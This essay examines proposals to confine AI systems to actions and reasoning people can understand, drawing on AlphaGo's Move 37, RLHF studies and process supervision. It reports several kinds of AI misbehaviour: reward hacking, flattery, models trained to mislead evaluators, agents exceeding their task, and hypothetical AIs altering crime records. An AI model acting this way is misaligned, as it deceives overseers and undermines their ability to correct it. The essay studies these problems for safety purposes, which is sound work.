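# Human comprehensibility as a deliberate safety limit on AI capability

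## What it means to make human understanding the limit

A comprehensibility limit is a rule or design that confines an AI system to actions, plans or reasoning that people can follow. Most research on overseeing AI treats the limits of human understanding as an obstacle, and tries to give overseers better ways to check AI work that no person could check unaided. A smaller group of proposals deliberately keeps AI systems within those limits. Supporters accept that a very capable AI will then do less than it could, in return for some assurance that it is not doing harm that nobody can see. The reasons for accepting this trade-off depend heavily on how developers train AI systems.

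### Training by results

Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can work even if nobody knows how to do the task, as long as the attempts can be scored.

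The best-known product of this method is AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built to play Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and compete for territory. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), the program first studied games between human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training strengthened the strategies that won. The human games taught it what people tend to play, but in the games against itself, training rewarded only winning, whether or not a person could have explained the moves.

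In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in Seoul. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge in a largely open part of the board, and professional commentators took the move for a mistake. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move had surprised him and that he had thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle of the game. Google, DeepMind's owner, put the probability of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. By Hassabis's account, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win roughly a hundred moves later. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a different Go engine, KataGo, would have made one exchange first and then played the same move, which is stronger evidence for the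 move than AlphaGo's win. Move 37 was therefore good, but most of the experts watching could not see why when AlphaGo played it.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training AI to stay within what people understand, points out that the move was good because the rules of Go specify the reward perfectly. Outside games, the reward usually only approximates what the designers want. A strategy that nobody understands might then be a discovery that people had missed, or a bad strategy that has led the system into unfamiliar situations where the score no longer reflects anything worth having. The paper does not assume that people will notice when they need to tell the two apart, or that they will do so correctly.

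The bad case is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. They may never come to understand it. A familiar example is the chatbot that flatters. Developers train it on people's ratings of its answers, and because people tend to rate agreeable answers well, the chatbot learns to tell users what they would like to hear. The training worked as intended, but the ratings were a poor measure of honesty.

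Developers now apply the same method to language models on a large scale, often with problems whose answers a computer can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model writes out a solution, a checker scores it, and an update makes successful solutions more probable. This is called outcome-based training when the score depends only on the result, regardless of how the model reached it. Before answering, the model writes what researchers call a chain of thought, which *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes as generating a series of intermediate steps instead of attempting the answer in one go.

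A reward for the final answer does not grade the chain of thought, even though the chain of thought looks like a student's working. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses models that reach correct answers to hard science questions by guessing and then testing the guess, when the question called for a derivation. It conjectures that this happens because, if only the final answer earns reward, guessing and testing always beats giving up, and the reward does not distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by guessing.

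### Filling in the definition

Anyone applying a comprehensibility limit must specify who the overseer is, what the overseer has to understand, and how well. The overseer is the person or group, with whatever tools they have, who judges what the AI does or proposes. The limit then allows the AI to do, or training to reinforce, only what the overseer can understand to the required degree before seeing how it turns out.

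Go players came to regard AlphaGo's Move 37 as brilliant after the game. If understanding an action afterward were enough, any action that worked would eventually qualify, and the limit would exclude only failures.

Under such a test, an action's merit counts only as far as the overseer recognizes it, which allows two kinds of error. The test can pass harmful actions that look sensible. In *MONA*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that every step toward a disastrous outcome might seem best to people. The test can also reject excellent actions because nobody can follow them. Supporters of a limit recognize this loss, and the paper itself says that a Move 37 would be hard and perhaps impossible to reach with its method.

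An AI can be confined to what its overseer understands in two ways. A rule applies when the AI acts, e.g. the overseer blocks any step they don't understand. A design applies earlier, during training, by never rewarding the AI for strategies beyond the overseer's understanding. The design is a looser limit. Farquhar and colleagues say only that their training gives an agent no incentive to use such strategies, and they leave open that the agent might pursue them anyway for reasons it picked up elsewhere.

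### What people have to understand

Under such a limit, people usually have to understand the reason for an action, such as why a move, a payment or a line of code serves the purpose. AlphaGo's Move 37 did not meet this standard for the commentators, who could see what the move was but had no idea what it was for.

For a large job, the overseer may settle for understanding how the AI has divided the task. Suppose an AI audits the accounts of a multinational company. No one could hold the whole audit in mind, but a person might see why it makes sense to split it by subsidiary and then by type of transaction, and might check any one piece. Researchers use the term "factored cognition" for splitting a large task into small ones that can each be understood and checked on their own. The overseer understands how the work is structured, but may find every piece clear and still not understand the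 plan as a whole.

The limit may instead apply to the written reasoning. The aim is then legible reasoning, which people can read and which reflects how the model reached its answer. A fluent justification written after the model has settled on an answer is readable but not legible in this sense, because it doesn't show how the model got there. Even a faithful record may not contain a reason. If a model guessed, tested the guess and wrote down that it had done so, the record describes its method fully but gives the reader no idea why the answer is what it is.

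The most ambitious choice is to require that people understand the machinery inside, the network of numbers that produces the behaviour. The Go match shows that this machinery can have little to do with the reason for an action. According to Redmond, one of DeepMind's programmers looked into the files after the game and found that AlphaGo had first rated Move 37 as roughly a one-in-ten-thousand possibility, on the edge of what it would consider, and had promoted the move after analysing the variations that followed. Redmond said that he still didn't really understand the mechanics. The finding helps explain how AlphaGo came to choose the move, but it does not help a Go player see why the move was good. A player can also explain the move's merit without knowing anything about neural networks.

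Most proposals for a comprehensibility limit apply it to the reason, the division of the task or the written reasoning. A limit on the machinery would allow only systems whose inner workings people can explain, and nobody can yet fully explain those of a large language model.

### How well they have to understand it

The strictest demand is that the overseer could have produced the plan. Farquhar and colleagues describe an approval method that comes close to this, and rank it among the safest and most restrictive options. The overseer works out how they would finish the job themselves from this point, and approves the AI's action only if it would help them do so. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, suggests why this is so restrictive. Anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as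 well by making those moves. Similarly, an AI that is allowed to do only what its overseer could have thought of will not out-think the overseer, although it can still work much faster and in many more places at once.

What a person "could have produced" is also hard to define. Lee Sedol won his fourth game against AlphaGo with Move 78. Google put the odds of a human playing it at one in ten thousand, the same as for AlphaGo's Move 37, so even moves that unlikely are evidently sometimes within human reach.

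A more moderate demand is that the overseer can see why a plan is good and how the proposed action helps, even if they would never have come up with the plan or been able to complete it. This relies on the common observation that judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. Farquhar and colleagues expect this demand to be the right choice in many cases.

The weakest demand is that the overseer can follow the plan once someone explains it. The entry *strong uncontainability*, on the web forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone from the tenth century, asked how to cool a house, might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. Given the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to cool anything until they had learned how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. They could not have produced the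 plan or seen its merit unaided, but with enough teaching they could follow it. The entry also raises the possibility that a machine far more intelligent than people might have methods that no explanation could make clear to them, just as none could make an air conditioner clear to a chimpanzee. Such methods would fail even the weakest demand.

If the AI can explain its plans, the overseer can understand and approve many more of them. The AI can also use its explanations to sway the overseer's judgment. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to argue for its action before the overseer judges it, but they warn that this can make reward hacking within a single action more likely, because a persuasive case for a bad action also earns approval.

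Where Move 37 falls on this scale depends on who judges it. Fan Hui, the European champion, had spent months playing against AlphaGo and advising its developers. He thought the move was strange, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board. The commentators, who had no such experience with the program, were still puzzled. A comprehensibility limit therefore varies with who is judging and what tools they have.

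The limit of human understanding also moves over time. A year after the match, *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) described how professional Go players were taking up openings that established theory had rejected. One was an early invasion of the corner. The textbook sequence for it had long been considered bad in the opening because it gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the customary follow-up moves, which kept most of the territory and conceded much less influence. At least one professional had already tried the idea in an official game. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean player, used another of the program's variations in a tournament and won. An overseer who had set the limit at accepted opening theory in 2015 would have had to revise it by 2017.

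### Widening the spotlight or staying inside it

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the choice between the two attitudes to human understanding with a "spotlight" that covers only those of an AI's possible strategies that human experts can understand. People know how to evaluate what the AI does within the spotlight but can only guess about the rest. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo as evidence that an AI trained by ordinary reinforcement learning will not stay within it by default.

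Scalable oversight aims to expand the range of AI strategies that overseers can judge, usually with AI help. An overseer might have one AI criticise another's work, or listen to two AIs debate. If overseers could judge everything the AI might do, no strategy would have to be off limits. The paper questions whether scalable oversight can extend that far, given how many strategies training can find. A comprehensibility limit instead restricts the AI to strategies that overseers can already judge. Overseers then don't need scalable oversight to help them recognise bad behaviour in strategies beyond their understanding.

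Scalable oversight and a comprehensibility limit combine easily, and the paper recommends combining them. A reader commenting on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues imagines a person grading a long chain of thought step by step while AI debaters argue over which next step is better. So far this is scalable oversight, but the grader would also be told to mark down any leap they cannot follow, even a correct one, and to prefer a longer series of understandable steps to the same conclusion. Marking down a correct step because a person cannot follow it is a small-scale comprehensibility limit, and a researcher who only wanted to extend human oversight would be unlikely to ask for it.

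### What the limit is not

Governments and companies could also restrain AI by capping the computing power that goes into it. This may well make AI systems weaker, but it would not necessarily make them understandable to people. Arbital points out that a program can be less competent than a person overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches among options that people find hard to think about, and suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are of this type. Conversely, no amount of hardware would let a program surprise a competent opponent at noughts and crosses, as long as the program did nothing outside the game.

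Interpretability research is closer to the subject. Bengio and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output. Knowledge from this research becomes part of a limit only when someone makes it a condition of going ahead. A company that studies its model, explains half of what it finds and releases the model anyway has done interpretability research without limiting anything. Conversely, a limit on the reasons for actions can operate without anyone looking inside the model.

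People are most likely to confuse this limit with a requirement for human approval. Bengio and colleagues use "human in the loop" for arrangements in which people keep the authority to decide, by reviewing and approving actions before the system carries them out. People can have that authority without understanding the actions they approve. In Seoul, for example, a human assistant placed all of AlphaGo's stones on the board. If DeepMind had given that assistant a veto, there would have been a human in the loop, but the assistant would presumably still have played Move 37 because of the program's record. A limit on comprehensibility that is imposed through training may not require anyone to be present when the AI acts.

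### A drug that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. Suppose an AI proposes a new drug of this sort. Would a comprehensibility limit rule it out?

If the limit applies to the reasons for actions, the answer depends on which action the AI proposes. Any pharmacologist can assess a proposal to test the compound on cells, then on animals, then on volunteers, even without knowing the compound's mechanism. A proposal to give it to patients straight away, because the AI has calculated that it will help, fails unless the overseer can follow the calculation. A proposal to prescribe it after a well-run trial passes, because a person can fully understand the doctor's reason, which is that patients who took it recovered more often than similar patients who did not. The tenth-century householder could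 have gained the same kind of reason for using the air conditioner by switching it on and feeling the room cool.

Under this limit, an overseer's reason for allowing an AI's action must concern that action, so a record of successful strategies is not enough, even though trial results can justify prescribing a drug that no one can explain. The trial tests the same compound that the doctor later prescribes, whereas an AI's next action may be unlike any in its record. An AI that earns reward by passing evaluations may also learn to pass them without doing what they were meant to check, while a compound cannot adjust itself to a trial.

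The same worry returns if the developers reward the AI for how well its drugs perform in trials. This is outcome-based training again, and it favours drugs that improve the trial's measurements, whether or not they make patients well. The people running the trial can understand every part of it and still miss a side effect they had no reason to measure. An overseer who found that unacceptable could also require an understanding of the drug's mechanism, but would then have to reject a drug that works if nobody understood how.

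## Three arguments for accepting the limit

Rejecting a drug that works is a loss, and a comprehensibility limit imposes similar losses wherever an AI could succeed by methods nobody understands. Supporters give three main reasons for accepting these losses. A limit would keep people able to catch an AI's mistakes. It would stop developers from training AI systems to pursue measures that only approximate what people want. And it would leave people in charge of their own institutions. These reasons often appear together, but they have different weak points, and someone who accepts one need not accept the others.

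### Preserving oversight

Much of the case that Farquhar and colleagues make for their training method comes down to an argument about correcting mistakes:

1. People can correct what an AI does only if they can recognise it as wrong, and for that they have to understand it.
2. AI systems trained on results will find strategies that people cannot assess.
3. The tools that help people assess such strategies may not improve as fast as the strategies do.
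4. As long as an AI keeps to strategies that people understand, they will usually notice when one is wrong.

Therefore, developers who want to remain able to correct an AI should keep it to strategies that people understand.

An obvious reply is that people often recognise mistakes by their effects without understanding the cause. An accountant can catch a payroll program that underpays staff without reading its code. Perhaps overseers should measure consequences carefully and not worry about reasons.

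That works when the effects come soon, show up in something people measure, and leave time to fix mistakes. Ought, a research organisation that works on using machine learning to support reasoning, lists tasks that lack these features, such as making policy, planning for institutions and predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines. It says that data on how such work turns out is expensive or impossible to collect. People already rely on understanding in cases like these. Nobody could test the James Webb Space Telescope in space before launch, and Ought points out that engineers expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and used well-understood modules. The claim that people must understand an action to see that it is wrong is therefore false for payroll software, but close to true for a pension reform whose faults would become clear only after many people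 had retired on it.

The prediction that training will produce strategies people cannot assess is also open to doubt, because much of the AI misbehaviour on record is easy to recognise. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, mentions an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against tricking people into helping them, but took other actions that were clearly outside their task, and people could see without new tools that this was wrong.

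However, a record of known incidents would not include a harmful strategy that nobody could assess. The record is therefore weak evidence against the prediction, and supporters cannot point to cases that confirm it. Move 37 offers better support, as does Pachocki's observation that the results of OpenAI's large training runs become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

Oversight tools may not keep pace with AI models, even when developers build them from those same models, because a person still has to understand what the tools show, and people do not improve with each new model. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that developers often supply more explanation than anyone can process. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved what people and AI achieve together. If another AI does the judging,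 somebody still has to know whether it is judging well. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on its main monitoring method, reading the models' chains of thought, although he hopes to repair it and supplement it with monitors that examine a network's internals.

The premise about tools is only that they may fall behind, which is hard to deny at present. That possibility justifies the limit only as a precaution, so if the tools catch up, the limit should be relaxed accordingly.

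The weakest premise is that people will notice the flaws in a strategy they seem to understand, since they also approve persuasive errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how training affects this tendency. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually build an automatic imitation of human raters and reward the model for outputs that the imitation rates highly. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the programs, the imitation rater checked only whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that people tended to judge programs by running a few simple tests.

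For 250 questions in each task, real people then judged the outputs produced before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

After training, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one imitation rater and from 47% to 70% with another, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

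The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on testing instead, and the programs often passed all of the evaluators' tests. To that extent the study supports a comprehensibility limit, since these evaluators were no longer judging the programs' reasoning, but their effects.

The evidence for the finding about wrong answers is now much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran part of the experiment and found that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The code had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The imitation rater never received the passage at all,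 so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

The critics made these repairs for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. On the programming task, they found that the original code had cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the solutions, which might have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's side, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. The reply defends the original design as realistic because many companies shorten texts in training and hurried raters do not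 check long documents.

The critics accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they dispute how much this experiment shows about ordinary training. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the newer model, the reward hacking did not return, but accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. The model learned to answer correctly only when the judge had the text that settled the question. That judge was a machine, so the result may not carry over to people. It does suggest that a limit should require overseers to have the relevant material and the time to check it, as well as a sense that they have followed the argument.

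### Avoiding training on results

A different argument concerns what training rewards, and would apply even if overseers had excellent tools:

1. For most of what people want from AI, any measure of success is only a proxy, a stand-in that usually goes along with the real goal.
2. When a powerful system optimises a proxy, the proxy comes apart from the goal.
3. An overseer's judgment in advance that an action is sensible is less dangerous to optimise than a measured result.

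Therefore, developers should reward an AI for actions that overseers judge sensible in advance, and not for measured results.

The best-known statement of the problem is by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A persuader can try many approaches and see which ones work. Trial and error is no use for helping Bob decide, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should lead to something good. Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

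In each pair, the first goal is already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can search huge numbers of strategies for ones that improve whatever people can measure. In his scenario, law enforcement eventually creates a false sense of security by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Investors want to do some good with their money, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have.

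Ought applies the same reasoning to the design of AI systems. Nobody can specify an objective such as avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it, so developers use measures that cannot fully separate what seems good from what is good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to raise the measure, Ought expects a sufficiently capable system to do so eventually. Its alternative is to build systems from parts whose roles people understand, each chosen because there is a good argument that it will do its job. Under this approach, which Ought calls "safety by construction", the assurance comes from how people put the system together, so they do not need a final score to show that it works. Ought claims only that this may avoid the failure. It also concedes that any neural network is trained on outcomes to some extent, because training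 sets the numbers inside it to whatever makes the whole network perform well.

In some tasks, such as winning at Go, the measure of success is the goal itself and not a proxy for it, so this argument gives no reason to rule out moves that nobody understands. Such tasks are rarer than they look. In programming, for example, passing tests is only a proxy for being correct. The problems that Wen and colleagues used had 34 tests each on average, of which their training reward used two, and even a program that passes every test can fail on a case that nobody thought to test.

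A more general objection is that societies already live with proxies. Schools teach to the exam and companies make their profits look better than they are, yet most schools still teach and most companies still make things people want. When the gaming gets bad enough, somebody notices and changes the measure. Christiano accepts that this will work for a while. But he argues that as the system becomes more complicated, fixing the measures will become too hard for human reasoning, and people will leave it to trial and error, guided by yet another measure.

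He offers this as a scenario, without data or dates, so the claim that proxies will diverge from what they are meant to measure under stronger optimisation remains partly a forecast. One part of the scenario seems to have held up. Seven years later, Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

The serious difficulty is that "looks sensible to the overseer" is also a proxy. Christiano himself warns that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Wen and colleagues studied such a proxy, since their imitation raters judged only the outputs, not what happened afterwards.

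Whether human approval is a safer proxy depends on what an AI can do to raise its score. Suppose a police force trains an AI to advise on reducing crime. If the reward is a fall in reported crime, the AI can raise its score with anything that lowers the figure, including making crimes harder to report, altering the records or getting rid of the official who publishes them. An AI that controls more has more ways to do this. Now suppose the reward is a police commander's opinion of each proposal before anyone acts on it. Altering the records afterwards doesn't raise the score, because the commander has already given it. The AI can still raise its score by making a bad proposal look good, for example by presenting a much longer complaint form as a way to collect better evidence.

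Gaming the commander's judgment is therefore less dangerous in one important way, because the AI gains nothing by interfering with the world after the judgment. But the protection has gaps. One bad proposal can do great damage if the commander approves it, and an AI trained hard on approval may get better at finding the commander's blind spots. An AI rewarded for a long series of approvals would also have a reason to shift the commander's opinions over time. And if the commander simply comes to favour whatever kind of proposal preceded a fall in the figures, training is again rewarding results, though indirectly. Christiano says that people still need data on results to improve, but that they also need to understand how to learn from it.

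### Keeping people able to steer

The remaining argument is about who governs, and does not assume that any AI system is trying to deceive anyone:

1. People who cannot follow a decision have authority over it in name only.
2. As AI takes over the work of companies and governments, people will be unable to follow more and more of the important decisions, unless they insist on being able to.
3. It would be a grave loss for people to have authority over those decisions in name only, even if every AI did what it was told.

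Therefore, people should require AI systems to keep such decisions understandable.

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. In their model, a well-informed boss picks the project she prefers, while a poorly informed boss does best to approve whatever her subordinate proposes. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the right to sign off.

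*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this worry to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to take some account of them. Governments funded by oil revenue can take less account of their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be able to do the same.

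Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which politicians still pass the laws but ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is. Citizens can question a human official, but an AI's decision may be too complex for people to review, and the review may itself depend on more AI. Among other remedies, they propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law, science and institutions on their own.

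People do, however, direct experts and machines they do not understand. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson presses this point against Christiano by asking the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse by appointing more capable people. Economists who model delegation usually assume that the worker is perfectly rational, and so about as clever as anyone could be, and they typically find that the employer loses only modestly.

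Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, doubt that these models settle the matter. The great majority of the models assume that the employer knows everything the worker could do, which may not hold for an AI whose strategies people cannot follow. After an extensive search that included conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the employer was the less rational party. Most of the models also assume that somebody can enforce the contract. One reader of their essay replied that employers in ordinary working relationships are unaware of many things, and that economists would have had strong reason to model this if it mattered much.

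Hanson himself lists conditions that make delegation harder: the people doing the work can hide what they know and do, results are noisy, nobody else could replace them, and they can easily coordinate. A child monarch with several rival ministers, a treasury that is visibly full or empty, and the power to dismiss anyone could rule quite well in ignorance. The same child would struggle if all the ministers were cousins, if their policies took thirty years to show results, or if only one of them knew how to run the treasury. A government that relied on many copies of one AI model for work that human officials could no longer do would be closer to the second situation.

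A further qualification is that people can have real authority over a decision without understanding how a person or machine reached it. They do have to understand its purpose and how it is likely to affect them. An airline passenger can know nothing about the engines and still decide where to go, because the passenger understands the destination and will notice if the plane lands somewhere else.

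Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make it hard for people to refuse to hand over decisions they cannot follow, because companies and states that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that do not. They also expect direct limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A requirement that decisions be understandable would face the same pressure, since it could also sacrifice value.

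Some people also deny that losing control would be so bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably tries to do what people want. It also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it as it develops and to use AI in responding.

The second point assumes that people will still be able to tell what is happening. Christiano thinks there may never be a clear moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, in part because people really will be getting richer for a while. The objection relies on people being able to respond, and keeping decisions understandable is one way to preserve that ability. The first point is harder to answer because it depends on whether people value steering for its own sake or only for its results. Someone who cares only about results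 and is confident that the AI will deliver them has little reason to accept this argument for the limit.

### Relying on the AI's values instead

A rival view is that long-term safety must depend on what the AI values, regardless of how much people can understand. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, whether it keeps to broad principles and acts reasonably when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long term. AI systems will work in conditions less and less like those of their training, and he writes that they must keep to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

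One weakness of comprehensibility limits is that an overseer's understanding protects people only while the overseer is judging the AI. A limit applied in training does not guarantee how the AI will behave afterwards. An AI with good values would not want to do harm even when nobody was judging it.

But Pachocki's essay also acknowledges that developers are far from securing such values. One method is to reward behaviour that another AI judges to be consistent with written principles. This can work very well on average and still fail in situations that training did not cover, as it did with the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Another method uses the model's early training text to give it good dispositions. If developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to think in ways that sound well-meaning but lead to whatever achieves the goal.

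Pachocki thinks that being able to test whether alignment has worked is currently arguably more important than the alignment methods, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models will behave in new situations. People have to do that testing with whatever understanding they have, so for now the rival view also depends on human understanding. Pachocki wants people to stay involved as AI takes over AI research, and wants developers to slow down when they lack confidence in its safety.

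He does not propose a comprehensibility limit. OpenAI's practice also conflicts with the argument about proxies. The company rewards its reasoning models for their results and tries not to reward or penalise their reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it.

If developers could give AI systems dependable values, the worry about proxies would be much weaker, because such a system would not exploit the gap between a measure and its purpose. Oversight would also matter less, though a well-meaning AI can still make mistakes. The argument about steering would be largely unaffected, since Kulveit and colleagues maintain that a society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully pursues the goals people gave it.

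### One pension plan under three limits

If a government asks an AI to redesign the state pension, it can correct the plan only if someone understands why each main provision is there and would spot a bad one. That person may be a specialist using AI tools, and need not be capable of devising the plan. Nobody has to understand the software that makes the payments, provided that officials test it, because wrong payments come to light within about a month. The plan itself can become more intricate as the specialist's tools improve.

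The argument about proxies applies to how the AI was trained, before the government asked it for a plan. By this argument, its developers should have rewarded steps that overseers found sensible in advance, rather than outcomes such as the satisfaction that pensioners reported a year after a reform. If they did so, the argument gives officials no particular reason to read the plan.

Legislators and voters can keep control of pension policy only if they can follow how the plan would affect them. A good explanation may be enough, and they need not know how the AI arrived at the plan or how the payment software works. But neither better tools for specialists nor good values in the AI make a more intricate plan acceptable. If only the ministry's actuaries can follow the plan, they may be able to correct it, but voters cannot judge whether they want it.

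## Judging the steps instead of the results

To reward an AI for sensible steps, developers need a way to build and train it without using the results. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, April 2022) is an early description of how this might work. It places AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers of outcome-based systems train all the parts together to improve a final score. In process-based systems, people divide a task into parts that make sense to them and directly supervise the reasoning in each part.

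A system's place on the spectrum depends on how training shaped its parts, so a diagram of the parts can mislead. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games. It has three neural networks. The first converts the board into an internal description, the second predicts how a move will change that description, and the third estimates how good the position is and which moves to consider. Training adjusted all three together to earn more reward, so the internal description need not correspond to anything a player would recognise, even though the second network looks like a model of the game.

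### A literature review and a business adviser

Ought's main example is a review of scientific studies. Someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them, and might begin like this:

1. Clarify the question: which kind of iron and supplement, what benefit they hope for, and how they will decide.
2. Search for papers, using the question and related terms.
3. Check whether each study addresses this question or a close one in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis combining several, and whether it is free of serious bias and glaring flaws.
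4. Discard any study that fails one of these checks.
5. If any studies remain, write a summary answer that explains the evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Stuhlmüller and Byun say this is far from a great process. But a person can judge most of the work without knowing whether iron helps. An AI that did the third step would learn from people's opinions on whether it had correctly identified a randomised trial, and never from whether anyone who took its advice felt better.

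They also describe three ways to build an AI adviser on business decisions, such as trades, product launches and hiring. In the outcome-based version, a network like MuZero learns to make whatever decisions lead to higher returns. In the process-based version, the AI imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, and the supervisor uses AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. The mixed version also starts from decisions that people would choose in advance, but it uses an opaque predictor of long-term returns to pick among those that look about equally good.

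Suppose the company has fifty applicants for a job. The outcome-based adviser might learn to favour people who are unlikely to ask for a raise, without anyone knowing. The process-based adviser would favour people whose records a manager found convincing. In the mixed version, the predictor's influence depends on how many applicants the managers consider equally good. It only breaks a tie if there are two, but if there are forty it does most of the choosing, for reasons nobody can follow. It still cannot choose anyone the managers would have rejected.

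Ought also favours process because long-range work yields little data on results. Training on results will therefore tend to produce AI that is good at keeping people watching videos, winning short arguments and predicting what will happen in thirty minutes, but not in thirty years. If people can divide long-range work into short tasks, they can demonstrate and correct each one without waiting decades to see how the whole turns out.

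A sensible-looking procedure may still be a bad one. People came to trust randomised trials partly because they saw that treatments that had impressed experienced doctors could fail, and nobody has comparable experience with thirty-year forecasts. But outcome-based training cannot provide that experience either, so the realistic alternative to a process-based system for these tasks is probably unaided human judgment.

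One reader of Ought's post doubted that process-based systems remain easier to understand as they grow. This reader expected that knowing the outcome a network was trained for, and the environment it was trained in, would make its failures easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. People might therefore better spend their limited time specifying the outcome. That is reasonable where they can specify the outcome, but it does not help with the long-range tasks Ought has in mind.

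### Two practices with one name

Researchers use "process supervision" for two different practices. Some reward correct steps because this helps a model reach correct answers, and they may use the results to work out which steps were correct. Others never reward results, so that training strengthens only steps that made sense to an overseer. Only the second practice creates a comprehensibility limit, because the first gives developers a reason to reward an effective step that nobody can follow.

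The early experiments mostly concerned accuracy. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the approaches on primary-school word problems with whole-number answers. They trained one version of a DeepMind language model to imitate worked solutions written by people. They gave another version five worked examples, then trained it by reinforcing those of its own solutions that ended in the right number. Each version wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and gave the most common answer.

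The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often (22.3% for the imitator and 23.5% for the version trained on answers). But when the answer was right, human raters found a faulty step in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions and 19.8% of the other version's. These rates are rough, because raters checked only 200 problems per model and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, or 31.7% if one was enough. In one example, which the researchers chose for being especially bad, the model wrote that there are two days in a day but still correctly worked out that someone uses twelve face masks in two days.

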